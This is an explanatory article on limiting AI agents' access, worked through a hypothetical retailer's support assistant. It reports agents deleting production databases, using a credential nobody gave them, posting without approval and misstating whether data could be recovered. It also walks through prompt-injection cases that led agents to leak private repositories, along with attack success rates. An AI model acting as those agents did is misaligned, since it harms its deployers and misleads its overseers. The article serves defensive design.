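Qwen3.5-4B is a small model, but the problem also occurs in more capable ones. Tu and Tu cite a benchmark called FORTIS that found substantial use of unnecessary privilege among ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Errors increased when requests were incomplete or emphasised convenience, and customers often write requests like that ("just sort out my refund, whatever is quickest").

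### Model error or open access?

Some people conclude from these incidents that the model made a mistake a competent employee would have avoided, while others conclude that the organisation gave a fallible program the means to destroy its data.

The PocketOS agent is the strongest case for blaming the model. It searched for a credential nobody had given it and made an irreversible change without checking what the volume contained. The Replit agent ignored repeated instructions and then gave false information about recovery. ToolPrivBench also shows that choosing a different model can make a difference, because all 11 models had the same tools and met the same errors, yet their rates ranged from 2.6% to 64.9%.

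Even so, a good score offers limited reassurance. Claude 4.6 Sonnet did best in the benchmark, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the same family. Crane stressed that he had paid for the best model available and given it explicit safety rules.

Other facts suggest that the organisations were at fault. PocketOS left a powerful token in an ordinary file, Railway carried out deletions immediately, and Replit let its agent develop on live data. Grigorev rejected Claude's advice to keep his two systems separate. The agent in his case also deserves some blame for replacing the state file, but an expert watched it announce the final command and saw nothing wrong. A human assistant could have made the same mistake.

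"The organisation" may also be more than one company. *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread by sungkhum on Railway's user forum, asked whether Railway would fix the weaknesses that had made the loss worse. One reply was that customers would be fine if they didn't leave a key in a random file, and another comment asked for tokens with narrower permissions. Both points are fair. PocketOS could have stored the token elsewhere, but only Railway could change how its service handled deletions.

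The companies' explanations tend to suit their interests. Abdelwahab blames the agent's loose interpretation of its task and recommends Railway's own tools for agents, whose fixed list of functions supposedly makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent can misuse a permitted function. Nolan cites a Financial Times report that an AWS outage in December followed changes that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, to make. Amazon, which sells both Kiro and cloud services, blamed "user error".

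Amazon denied that AI caused a later incident, but said that its systems had let a user's error have a "broader impact than it should have". Whether or not Amazon was right about the cause, it conceded that missing limits made the damage worse. Nolan, citing CNBC, reports that an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before a meeting about them.

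Both readings can be true, since each database was lost through a bad decision and the access to carry it out. But they lead to different fixes. Suppose an agent with an account-wide token handles 10,000 tasks a month, with a one in 10,000 chance of a disastrous deletion in each one. The chance of at least one such deletion in a month is about 63%. With a model that makes this mistake a tenth as often, the chance falls to about 10% a month but is still about 70% over a year. If the token can't delete databases, the agent can't use it to cause this kind of loss, however often the model makes mistakes.

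The evidence therefore favors fixing access first over waiting for a better model. A better model would still help, especially with work like Grigorev's, where the agent needs permission to delete something and has to choose the right target. But the retailer can check in an afternoon whether an old token still works, while a week's trial of its assistant is too short to measure a one in 10,000 failure.

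## How can other people turn the assistant's access to their own ends?

The agents that deleted databases did so by accident, but an attacker can deliberately try to cause the same kind of mistake until one happens. Other people can exploit an assistant's access by writing text that the assistant will read and mistake for an instruction, by asking a shared assistant for things they couldn't open themselves, or by stealing the credentials that connect it to other systems. These routes need separate defences because a model that never followed a planted instruction would still answer a colleague's request for restricted files, and a thief could use stolen credentials without going through the model.

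### Why outside text can steer a model

Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection. If a web shop pasted a visitor's name into a database command, a visitor could type part of a command instead of a name, and the database would run it. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted text. Programmers largely solved the database problem by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text.

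Language models have no equally dependable separation, because everything reaches them as one sequence of tokens, which are small pieces of text. Developers can mark who each part came from and train the model to give some parts more weight. But the markers are also input, and the model tends to follow them only because of its training, so it can fail to do so when a message is unlike those it was trained on.

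A safeguard of this kind works only with some probability. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast it with a processor's memory protection, which consistently prevents anything stored in a protected area from running. A model that refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still accepts 1%, and attackers can search for wording that it will accept.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. When an assistant has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content to fetch the data and send it to the attacker. The retailer's assistant meets these conditions because it reads customer records and emails from strangers, and sends emails.

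Outgoing channels are easy to overlook. An assistant that can't send email may still be able to load an image from the web or show the user a link, and the address of either can carry stolen data. Willison reports that vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by closing the channel. They can't do this for a customer who combines one company's mailbox tool with another's web tool, and MCP makes such combinations easy.

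Removing any one of the three elements prevents this kind of theft, but doing so takes some care. Suppose the retailer lets its assistant write only to the address on an order. That stops a thief who has never ordered anything, but one who buys a kettle has an address on file and can have other people's records sent there. The retailer also needs to limit which records the assistant can open while answering that customer.

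The trifecta covers data theft but not other harms. An attacker who plants an instruction to refund an undamaged kettle doesn't need the assistant to see private data or send a message out. The assistant only has to read untrusted text and be able to issue refunds. Meta's Rule of Two, a later design rule, therefore lists the ability to change a system as a danger alongside the ability to send data out.

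### Private code on GitHub

Two demonstrations on GitHub show how the trifecta arises in ordinary work. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository (a project's store of code), and developers increasingly have agents read these issues.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a test account with one public repository and several private ones. The researchers planted an instruction in a public issue, then asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4 to look through the open issues. The agent read the private repositories and published details from them in a public pull request, including the names of private projects, the account holder's salary and a plan to move to South America. By default, the software asked users to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

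The test leaked only data from the researchers' demonstration account. GitHub's server had no bug to repair, because every tool worked as intended. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a partial safeguard that blocks tool calls in public repositories if it detects a secret in them, such as a password. This filter would probably have missed much of what the demonstration exposed, including a salary and a plan to move abroad, because such details don't look like passwords.

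The same weakness appeared in a newer GitHub product a year later. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the security company Noma tested an agent that answered issues without human approval and had permission to read an organisation's other repositories. A planted request led it to post a private README, a file that describes a project, as a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but a small change in wording got past them.

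Noma took one private file in a test. It is unknown how many organisations have a similarly broad setup. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that the flaw had no code fix and that GitHub had not added Noma's proposed warning to its documentation.

Attackers are also trying this outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) began a study of Claude Code's GitHub integration after seeing injection attempts in public repositories. The researchers found that the agent's file-reading tool could open a file containing the workflow's credentials, even though Anthropic had removed credentials from the commands the agent ran. Anthropic has since blocked access to that file, but patches like this don't change the model's tendency to follow planted text.

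Narrow access would have changed the outcome of both demonstrations. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting that restricts an agent to named repositories. If Noma's agent had been restricted to the public repository, no wording in the issue could have made it fetch the private file. It could still have posted a false answer in the organisation's name, because posting answers was its job. The same setting can hide unapproved content, but this is of little use to an agent whose task is to sort bug reports from strangers.

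### Colleagues and shared assistants

A colleague can get restricted information from an assistant without tricking the model. An article by the security company Wing Security in The Hacker News describes a marketing agent with broad access to customer data. A new employee with limited permissions asks it why customers are leaving, and its answer includes details about individual customers that he couldn't have opened himself. This makes the agent a confused deputy, and the log doesn't record who asked. Wing's example is an illustration rather than a documented incident, and the company sells a product for finding such gaps.

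The best-known real-world reports concern Microsoft's Copilot, which searches a company's documents and emails. In November 2024, Business Insider reported that Copilot had let customers' employees read HR documents and chief executives' emails, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents*. Microsoft responded with new tools and a guide to address "oversharing", its term for letting too many people open a file.

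Checking the asker's permissions would solve the problem in Wing's example, but Copilot already did that. Microsoft says that Copilot shows people only what they already have permission to view, as People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* reports. Old sharing settings and oversized groups had given employees access that nobody intended, and Copilot made the files easy to find, so these companies also had to correct the permissions.

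It is hard to tell how many companies have had such leaks. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for agents, says in People Matters that his company has seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees who shouldn't have had it, but he doesn't name any.

Asana, which makes project management software, ran an MCP server that gave many companies' assistants access to their own projects. A bug in it "could have potentially exposed" one company's information to MCP users at other companies, according to an Asana notice quoted by UpGuard (2025). Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports that about 1,000 customers were affected, but this figure counts customers whose data may have been exposed, not those whose data was confirmed to have been read. SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025) reports that Asana kept the server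 offline from 5 to 17 June 2025 and reset every connection.

Meta has confirmed an internal data exposure, though the assistant didn't hand over the files itself. Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* reports that an agent's unapproved action led to employees gaining unauthorised access to company and user data. According to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, an engineer asked an in-house agent about a colleague's technical question in March 2026, and it posted an answer to the internal forum without his approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see data they weren't cleared for. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data and stressed that the agent had only answered a question.

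Requiring approval before the agent posted might have prevented this. Removing the agent's access to sensitive data would not have, because the person who followed the advice supplied the access. The incident is therefore partly a mistake of the kind described in the previous section, and the Copilot reports are the better example of an assistant revealing files to the wrong staff.

At the kitchenware retailer, a clerk might ask a shared assistant to summarise today's complaints. If the assistant's access were limited to that task, it would not be able to open the salary files, even if the clerk's own login could. But if her job includes looking up any order in her queue, she can still ask the assistant for a neighbour's address when the neighbour's order is in that queue.

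### The stolen Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is a chat assistant for company websites, owned at the time by the sales software company Salesloft. Customers connected it to their Salesforce databases so that it could use and record information about potential buyers. Each connection relied on an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service use another without the customer's password.

Thieves used those tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce databases between 8 and 18 August 2025, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025). Salesforce accepted the tokens as it was designed to, so the thieves didn't need to find a flaw in it or deceive Drift's chatbot. Google's researchers told reporters that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations.

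The thieves then searched the exported records for passwords and keys to other systems. Cloudflare, an internet services company, reported in *The impact of the Salesloft Drift breach on Cloudflare and our customers* (2025) that the thieves had taken the text of its customer support cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in that text. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, which cut off access through Drift but couldn't recover the copied data.

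A token that could only add new sales contacts would have been little use for copying years of support cases. Short-lived tokens would also have given the thieves less time. Neither measure fully solves the problem if thieves control the system that stores or issues the tokens, because they can collect each new one as it appears. Salesloft's investigators found that the thieves had entered Drift's cloud systems and taken the tokens there. Even so, narrow permissions at each customer would have limited what each token could open.

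### Misuse inside the permitted scope

The following comparison applies the three routes to the retailer, assuming that a task credential opens one order and expires when the task ends.

| Route | With broad access | With access held to the task | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text in a customer's email | Theft of up to 60,000 customer records, or refunds of any size | One order, and a refund of up to $42 | A refund for an undamaged kettle |
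| A clerk's question to a shared assistant | Salary files and supplier contracts | Orders in her queue | Curiosity about a neighbour's order |
| A stolen credential | Everything the key opens until someone revokes it | One order until the task ends | Misuse during the task, or further theft if the thief can get new credentials |

The kettle refund is the hardest of these losses to prevent by limiting access, because the assistant is permitted to issue refunds. The thief may not need to plant an instruction, since she can simply claim that the lid arrived cracked. Even with refunds capped at $1,000 a day, false claims could cost the retailer $30,000 in 30 days, so someone still has to notice the pattern of claims.

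Small permissions can also add up. If each task's credential opens one order and reveals one address, 200 tasks can reveal 200 addresses. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such totals among the main unsolved problems in controlling agents. The retailer could count refunds and lookups per customer and per day, across all tasks, and pause the assistant when the numbers look unusual. It would need to keep that count outside the model, because each conversation may look innocent on its own.

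### How often models follow injected instructions

Whether a planted instruction works depends partly on the model. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Contestants hid instructions in material such as emails, documents and code, and tried to make an agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply to the user. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded.

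Attacks sometimes succeeded against each of the 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference. More capable models were only slightly more resistant overall.

These percentages count every attempt, including clumsy ones, and a determined attacker doesn't stop after one failure. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from another Gray Swan test that used only very strong attacks. A single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. With ten attempts, at least one succeeded in 33.6% of cases, and with 100 attempts, in 63.0%. After 100 attempts, the rate was about 88% for GPT-5.1 and about 92% for Gemini 3 Pro.

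If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The lower figure for Opus 4.5 suggests that it resists some attacks however often they are repeated, while others succeed quickly. A low average may therefore hide a few tasks on which the model is easy to fool.

Gray Swan, which designed both tests, sells security testing but didn't develop the models. Developers have since released models whose rates may well be lower. The 0.5% rate also doesn't predict what share of the retailer's emails would succeed in an attack, because most customers aren't attackers and the rate for those who are depends on their skill and patience.

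### Better models or outside limits?

Some developers already rely on models and automatic checks for more of the protection. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, notes that Anthropic has made auto mode the default for several paid plans of Claude Code, and describes the company as very confident in it. In auto mode, software decides instead of the user whether most actions are safe enough to proceed. The case for this approach is reasonable. People also fall for fraudulent emails, and organisations still let them send payments. It would seem odd to demand perfection only from the model if it made such mistakes less often than a careful clerk.

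Willison thinks this standard is too low for security. He is suspicious of filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because attackers will concentrate on the other 5%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) supports his concern by showing that a defence can do well against older attacks and still fail against someone who has studied it. The researchers tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most defences had found attack success rates near zero.

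An assistant also differs from a careful clerk in scale. Thousands of deployers may use the same model, so a message that fools one deployer's assistant may fool many others, whereas a trick that fools one clerk may not fool her colleague. In the Gray Swan competition, some attack strategies worked across many tasks and several model families.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre goes further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), warning that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection because models don't separate data from instructions. It advises them to design systems that limit the damage. Christodorescu and colleagues likewise describe building provable defences on a model as "a challenging—perhaps impossible—task". Neither argument rules out a new model architecture that keeps instructions and data apart, and such a model might prove them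 wrong. Further training of present models can lower the failure rate, but it doesn't supply that separation.

Bargury also wants protection outside the model, but he doesn't put access limits first. He compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to a game of "Whac-a-Mole" and recommends assuming that they will find it, then detecting misuse and reacting quickly. He is right that no company will classify every file correctly. But while a company can reverse a wrong refund after detecting it, detection comes too late if an employee has already seen the list of planned redundancies.

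The disagreement matters most where a single successful attack would do great harm. Suppose the retailer receives 100 hostile emails a month and its model follows 0.5% of them, or one every two months on average. The model is good enough if each successful attack costs the retailer a $42 refund, but not if one could expose 60,000 customer records. In that case, as with the deleted databases, removing the access is a surer remedy than waiting for a better model.

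## How can access be limited to the task in hand?

The kitchenware retailer wants its assistant to be able to refund one cracked kettle and nothing else. It gives the assistant its own identity, linked to the person the assistant is serving. It then issues a short-lived credential for one task and one system, checks every tool call outside the model, and cancels the credential when the task ends. Ordinary security software can already do most of this. Working out what access the task needs from a message such as "my kettle's broken, please sort it out" is harder.

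### Identity, credential, check and withdrawal

If the assistant logs in as a clerk, the retailer can't tell which of the two looked up an order. OpenAI therefore advises companies to give agents identities separate from those of their staff, and to link each agent to the person whose work it is doing. Microsoft recommends that each agent also have a named owner and a written purpose. It suggests keeping the agent's identity stable and setting time limits on its permissions, because a new identity for every task would be hard to manage.

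At the retailer, the assistant might log in each morning as "support-assistant", with the support manager as its owner. This login only identifies the program and doesn't give it access to any orders. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping the login separate from the assistant's permissions, because a login that carried both could end up giving access to everything.

When the customer writes about her kettle, the retailer's software opens a task that records who asked, which order she means and what the assistant may do. In OpenAI's design, this record is a token tied to the agent and to whoever started the work. The agent's software exchanges the token for narrower, short-lived credentials, each limited to one system and one kind of action. For the kettle complaint, it might obtain one credential to read order 48213 and another to refund up to $42 on it, both valid for ten minutes.

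Not every system accepts credentials this narrow. According to Surapani and colleagues, a fixed key usually gives access to a whole account or service. An OAuth token can expire and can be limited to one service, but a typical permission such as "email.send" doesn't specify the recipient or the purpose. A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token carry the details of a particular transaction. If the retailer's payment service doesn't support a similar feature, the retailer can put a small program between the assistant and the service that holds the broad key and forwards only requests that fit the task.

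Software outside the model then compares every tool call with the task. OpenAI recommends placing such checks as close as possible to the effect they limit, so the payment service should enforce the refund limit itself. Microsoft likewise wants each system to check the caller's permissions on every call instead of relying on the agent's software to do it. If the payment service relied on an earlier check, one bug in the retailer's software could let any refund through.

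Once the customer has her $42, the retailer's software cancels both credentials. The ten-minute limit is a backstop in case it fails to. However, Parkinson and colleagues point out that a cancellation takes time to reach every system, and that a request already on its way will still go through.

### Acting for a user or under its own account

An assistant can act on a user's behalf with that user's permissions, or it can act under its own account with permissions that are the same for every user. Each arrangement has a different weakness.

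If a clerk at a retailer still has access to salary files she no longer needs, an assistant acting on her behalf has that access too. The retailer can instead give the assistant its own account without access to those files, but then a junior clerk and the finance manager get the same answers, because the account's permissions don't depend on who is asking.

Many tasks require an assistant to use both its own account and the user's identity. The customer has no login at the payment service, so the assistant can't use her permissions to refund her. It has to issue the refund through its own account and use her identity to establish which orders she may ask about. This is sensible as long as the retailer records whether each permission comes from the assistant's account or the customer's identity. Microsoft reports that teams often leave this unsettled until an incident, when the logs record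 which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call.

### The intersection rule

The following rule combines the two arrangements and adds the task:

**Permitted access = what the user may do ∩ what the deployer allows this assistant ∩ what the task needs**

The symbol ∩ means the overlap, so the assistant may do something only if it appears in all three sets. For a customer, "what the user may do" includes what she is entitled to request, since she can't issue refunds herself. In the kettle case, the sets might look like this:

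| | Orders it may read | Refunds it may issue | Emails it may send |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer may request | Her own three orders | Up to the price paid on those orders | Replies to her own address |
| The retailer allows this assistant | Any order | Up to $50 | Any customer with an order |
| The task needs | Order 48213 | $42 on order 48213 | One reply to her |
| Permitted | Order 48213 | $42 on order 48213 | One reply to her |

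The task is the narrowest set here, so it determines the result. The other two sets matter when the software identifies the task incorrectly. If planted text makes it include order 48214 in the task, the request fails because that order belongs to someone else. If it wrongly includes a $420 refund, the assistant still can't refund more than $50. The worst remaining mistake is a refund of up to $50 on one of the customer's own orders.

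Some credentials can enforce the rule that a helper agent never receives more access than the agent that called it. Surapani and colleagues describe macaroons, which are credentials that the holder can restrict further before passing them on. The retailer's assistant could add "only order 48213" and "one use" to its own refund credential and give the result to the payments agent. These restrictions work only if the payment service can interpret them.

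But a limit on each helper doesn't limit what they can do in total. If the assistant calls two payments agents and gives each permission to refund $42, the customer could receive $84. Parkinson and colleagues solve this by having helpers share a single allowance with the agent that called them. For a refund, the payment service can also prevent this by rejecting any payment that would take the total refunded above the price paid.

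### One refund at five levels

"Permission to issue refunds" can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. The retailer therefore has to apply the rule at five levels:

| Level | Limit for the kettle task | Example of what it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools the model can see | The refund tool appears for complaints but not for delivery questions | A refund during a conversation about a delivery date |
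| Whether this call is needed now | No refund until the order lookup has succeeded | A payment for an order that doesn't exist |
| Which order and amount | Order 48213, up to $42 | A refund of $420 |
| How much data comes back | The item, delivery date and price paid | A leak of her phone number |
| What passes to a helper | The order number, amount and task number | A payments agent that can read her other messages |

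In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) argue that the list of visible tools is a security control. If an agent that only summarises email can see a tool for sending it, only the model's judgement prevents its use. Their system gives every tool a risk level and reveals a risky one only when the task has reached the point where it is needed and a trusted source has authorised it. In their own controlled test, planted instructions never led an agent to use a hidden high-risk tool, and seven commercially hosted models showed the same pattern.

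This protection failed when planted text could forge the authorisation. If a customer only has to say the lid is cracked to reveal the refund tool, anyone willing to lie can reveal it. The method also doesn't prevent a refund of the wrong amount once the tool is visible, so the retailer still needs to limit which order can be refunded and for how much.

Access can also be limited at each step of a task. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends having the agent write its whole plan before it reads any outside material, then giving it only the tool for the current step. If the plan is to calculate a cost and email the result, the agent can't send email while it is calculating. Text it reads along the way can't add a step to the plan, though it can still corrupt what a later step sends. The plan is also harder to change when something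 unexpected happens.

A lookup changes no data, so it is easy to forget how much it returns. Everything the order system returns goes into the model's working text, where planted instructions may cause the model to misuse it. OpenAI notes that tool results may also go to the company that hosts the model. The retailer can reduce both risks by having the lookup return three fields instead of the full record.

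A helper needs less information than the assistant, but its work should still be traceable to the customer. Surapani and colleagues warn that a helper may receive a partial description of the job and call a tool with a credential that identifies only the software. The call is genuine, but nobody can connect it to the person who asked for it. Giving the helper the task number preserves that connection without sharing the whole conversation.

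### The GitHub token, worked through

Parkinson and colleagues' GitHub example illustrates how much access these limits can remove. A summary of one repository's issues needed two read-only tools, but the broad token gave access to about 40, including 16 that can write.

In the worked example, the user has 50 repositories, 48 of them private. If every tool worked in every repository, the token would allow about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, including 800 that can write. The summary needs two of these combinations. The true total is lower because some tools don't act on a repository, but at least 95% of the tools are unnecessary for this task.

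Hiding the other 38 tools would leave 100 combinations. The agent could no longer write anything, but it could still read issues in the private repositories. Limiting the tools to one repository as well would leave only the two combinations that the task needs.

A narrow token limits what both the agent and anyone who steals the token can do. If the agent's software hides some tools but the token stays broad, a thief who steals the token can still use the hidden tools.

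A token limited to one task may not cover the user's next task, but the deployer can obtain a new token for each task instead of a broad one for all of them. According to Parkinson and colleagues, GitHub already issues registered apps tokens that cover only named repositories and permissions and expire after an hour. A summary takes much less than an hour, so the software should cancel the token as soon as the task is done.

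### Limits on combinations

Several permissions can each be necessary for a task and still be dangerous together. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore says that within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

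A session lasts until the software clears the text the model is working from. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not act alone. Meta requires a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta gives an example of removing each property. A travel assistant reads the web and has access to the user's private details, so it needs her approval before booking anything. A research assistant can browse freely and fill in forms, so it works in an isolated browser without access to the user's accounts. A programming agent can change a company's live systems, so its developers filter out material from untrusted sources.

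The retailer's assistant has all three properties, since it reads a stranger's email, opens a private record and pays out money. Under Meta's rule, either a clerk has to approve the refund or something else has to validate it reliably. The payment service's checks on the order, the amount and the destination might count as reliable validation. They prevent the assistant from paying a stranger, but they can't confirm that the lid is cracked. That risk seems acceptable for a $42 refund, but it would not be for sending an email that could contain other people's records.

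Another option is to split the work into two sessions. In the first, a model reads the customer's email and fills in a form with an order number and a type of complaint. In the second, the assistant sees the form and the order but not the email, and can issue the refund. The form needs fixed choices, because a free-text box could carry an instruction planted in the email into the second session. Starting a new session with the same email would give no protection against such instructions.

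Meta describes the Rule of Two as a supplement to least privilege, since the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes or excess access. The founder's account of the PocketOS deletion mentions no planted text. If there was none, the agent complied with the rule and still deleted the company's database.

### Rules that software enforces: Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks every tool call against written rules. For the kettle, the rules might be:

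- Allow an order lookup if the order number is 48213.
- Allow a refund if the order number is 48213 and the amount is no more than $42.
- Allow an email if the recipient is the address on that order.

Progent blocks any tool call that no rule allows. The check doesn't involve a model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result, whatever a customer's email says.

People can't write new rules for every request, so a language model writes them from the user's instructions and can propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that tests logical statements, then checks whether the changed rules would allow any call that the old ones didn't. If so, somebody has to approve the change. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically.

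In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rule allows the agent only to find that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent therefore needs approval to read the emails and post on Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules narrow automatically to allow messages to that name only. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if the agent tries to follow this instruction, it cannot forward the inbox because no rule allows it to send email.

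Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks with planted instructions. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel, and office work such as email and calendars, while ASB covers ten other kinds of agent.

| Test | Agent's model | Successful attacks without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
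| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

These results assume a careless user who approves every request for wider permissions. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the first set of rules alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. When a person reviewed those rules and every request for wider permissions, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the changes widened permissions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make, though a busy clerk might make them less carefully.

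Progent makes less difference with a newer model on the AgentDojo test. Without Progent, GPT-4o followed planted instructions in about 40% of attacks, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in fewer than 7%. Progent's benefit therefore falls from about 39 percentage points to about six, although it still stops more than 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Claude Sonnet 4 is several generations old, so the benefit on this test could be even smaller with current models. The test uses fixed attacks, so attackers who adapt to Progent may succeed more often.

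*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and because planted text may cause updates that loosen the rules. Progent's May 2026 version addresses the second problem by requiring approval for any update that widens access. This shifts the risk to the approver, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong approval or an ambiguous request can still give the agent too much access.

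Deployers also need to be careful with Progent's fixed rules, which apply to every task and override the task's own rules. In the AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues used them to allow non-sensitive, read-only tools. If the retailer classed order lookups as non-sensitive and allowed them in the same way, the fixed rules would override the limit to order 48213, and the assistant could read all 60,000 customer records during any task.

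Progent can't prevent harm that its rules allow. Most of its failures on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, so the model that wrote the rules allowed them.

### Elastic least privilege

Progent requires approval to widen an agent's access, but the agent gives up nothing by holding it. Parkinson and colleagues propose to change this with elastic least privilege, in which extra access uses up part of the agent's limited budget. The proposal is untested, and its only figures come from a short simulation using values the researchers chose to illustrate the idea.

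Each agent has a baseline, the small amount of access it always holds. Its owner also sets an envelope, the most access it may request without a policy change. Above both is a ceiling, which rules out actions and combinations of actions that the agent may never be allowed. Extra access comes as a temporary grant, which in the example lasts up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. The agent can return a grant early to save its budget.

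The price per minute depends on how powerful the access is. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The system then multiplies the total by a factor that increases as the agent approaches a forbidden combination:

**Multiplier = 1/(1 − φ)**

Here φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already has. Meta's rule lists three properties, so a session with one of them has φ = 1/3 and a multiplier of 1.5. With two, φ is 2/3 and the multiplier is 3. With all three, the formula would divide by zero, but the system refuses the request before calculating a price.

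In the GitHub example, the agent always reads public issues, which are untrusted text, so it starts with one property. Reading a public repository's code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write there adds the second property, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent that asks for both at once and keeps them for 20 minutes uses 240 units. One that reads for six minutes, then writes for six and gives back its access uses 93, including a small addition for repeated requests that raises the rate in the last six minutes to 14 units a minute.

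A session keeps its properties after a permission expires. An agent that has read private code still has that code in its working text, so letting it publish would be dangerous even after it lost access to the file. In a simulated attack, an issue contains instructions for the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent gains read access to eight private repositories, but its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The ceiling blocks both of its attempts to publish.

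The ceiling prevents the leak, and the budget limits how much code the agent holds and for how long. The prices are meant to steer the model towards narrower plans, but they add no guarantee, and nobody has tested whether models would respond to them. The guarantees from the ceiling and the budget depend on every credential passing through the system that issues grants. A forgotten token in an ordinary file, like the one the PocketOS agent found, would bypass both.

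The scheme doesn't suit the retailer very well. Its assistant reads a customer's email and then her order, so it already has two of the three properties. Issuing a refund would add the third, which the scheme doesn't allow. The retailer would need either the owner to approve an exception for each refund or a trusted way to clean the information and pass it to another session. The scheme suits programming agents better, because they can often do useful work with one or two of the properties.

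### Technical standards

There is no agreed standard yet for giving agents identities and permissions. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. An IETF working group has adopted it and replaced it with a new draft. The July text (IETF, 2026) applies existing standards such as OAuth 2.0 to agents and identifies gaps, rather than defining new protocols. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which OpenAI's guide lists among the frameworks still under development.

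A standard token could authorize the assistant to refund $42 on order 48213 through the payment service, but it would not determine whether the customer needs a refund.

### Deciding what the task needs

"Please sort out my kettle" could mean a refund, a replacement or a new lid. Each requires different permissions, and the customer may not know which she wants. Surapani and colleagues give the office example "triage these tickets", which gives a goal but doesn't specify which tickets the agent may change or whom it may contact. A person or a system has to turn that goal into limits that software can check.

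*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as excessive if the user's request doesn't authorise it or if the agent could complete the task without it. The paper applies this definition to skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. One skill tracks periods of concentrated work. When a user asks for a graph of the past week, it also sends the report to an outside account and collects the history of commands typed on the computer. Sending the report would be legitimate if the user had asked for it, so the skill's permissions alone can't show whether an action is excessive.

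Wu and colleagues tested suspicious actions by generating requests that each skill might receive, removing the action and checking whether the task still succeeded. They confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or 9.6%. In a further test, restricting those actions reduced the number that occurred by 88.56%, and the agents still completed all the legitimate tasks tested. This method works well for software that people can test before installing. The retailer could similarly replay old complaints in a test system to find permissions that a kind of task never needs, but it can't run a live refund twice to check whether it was necessary.

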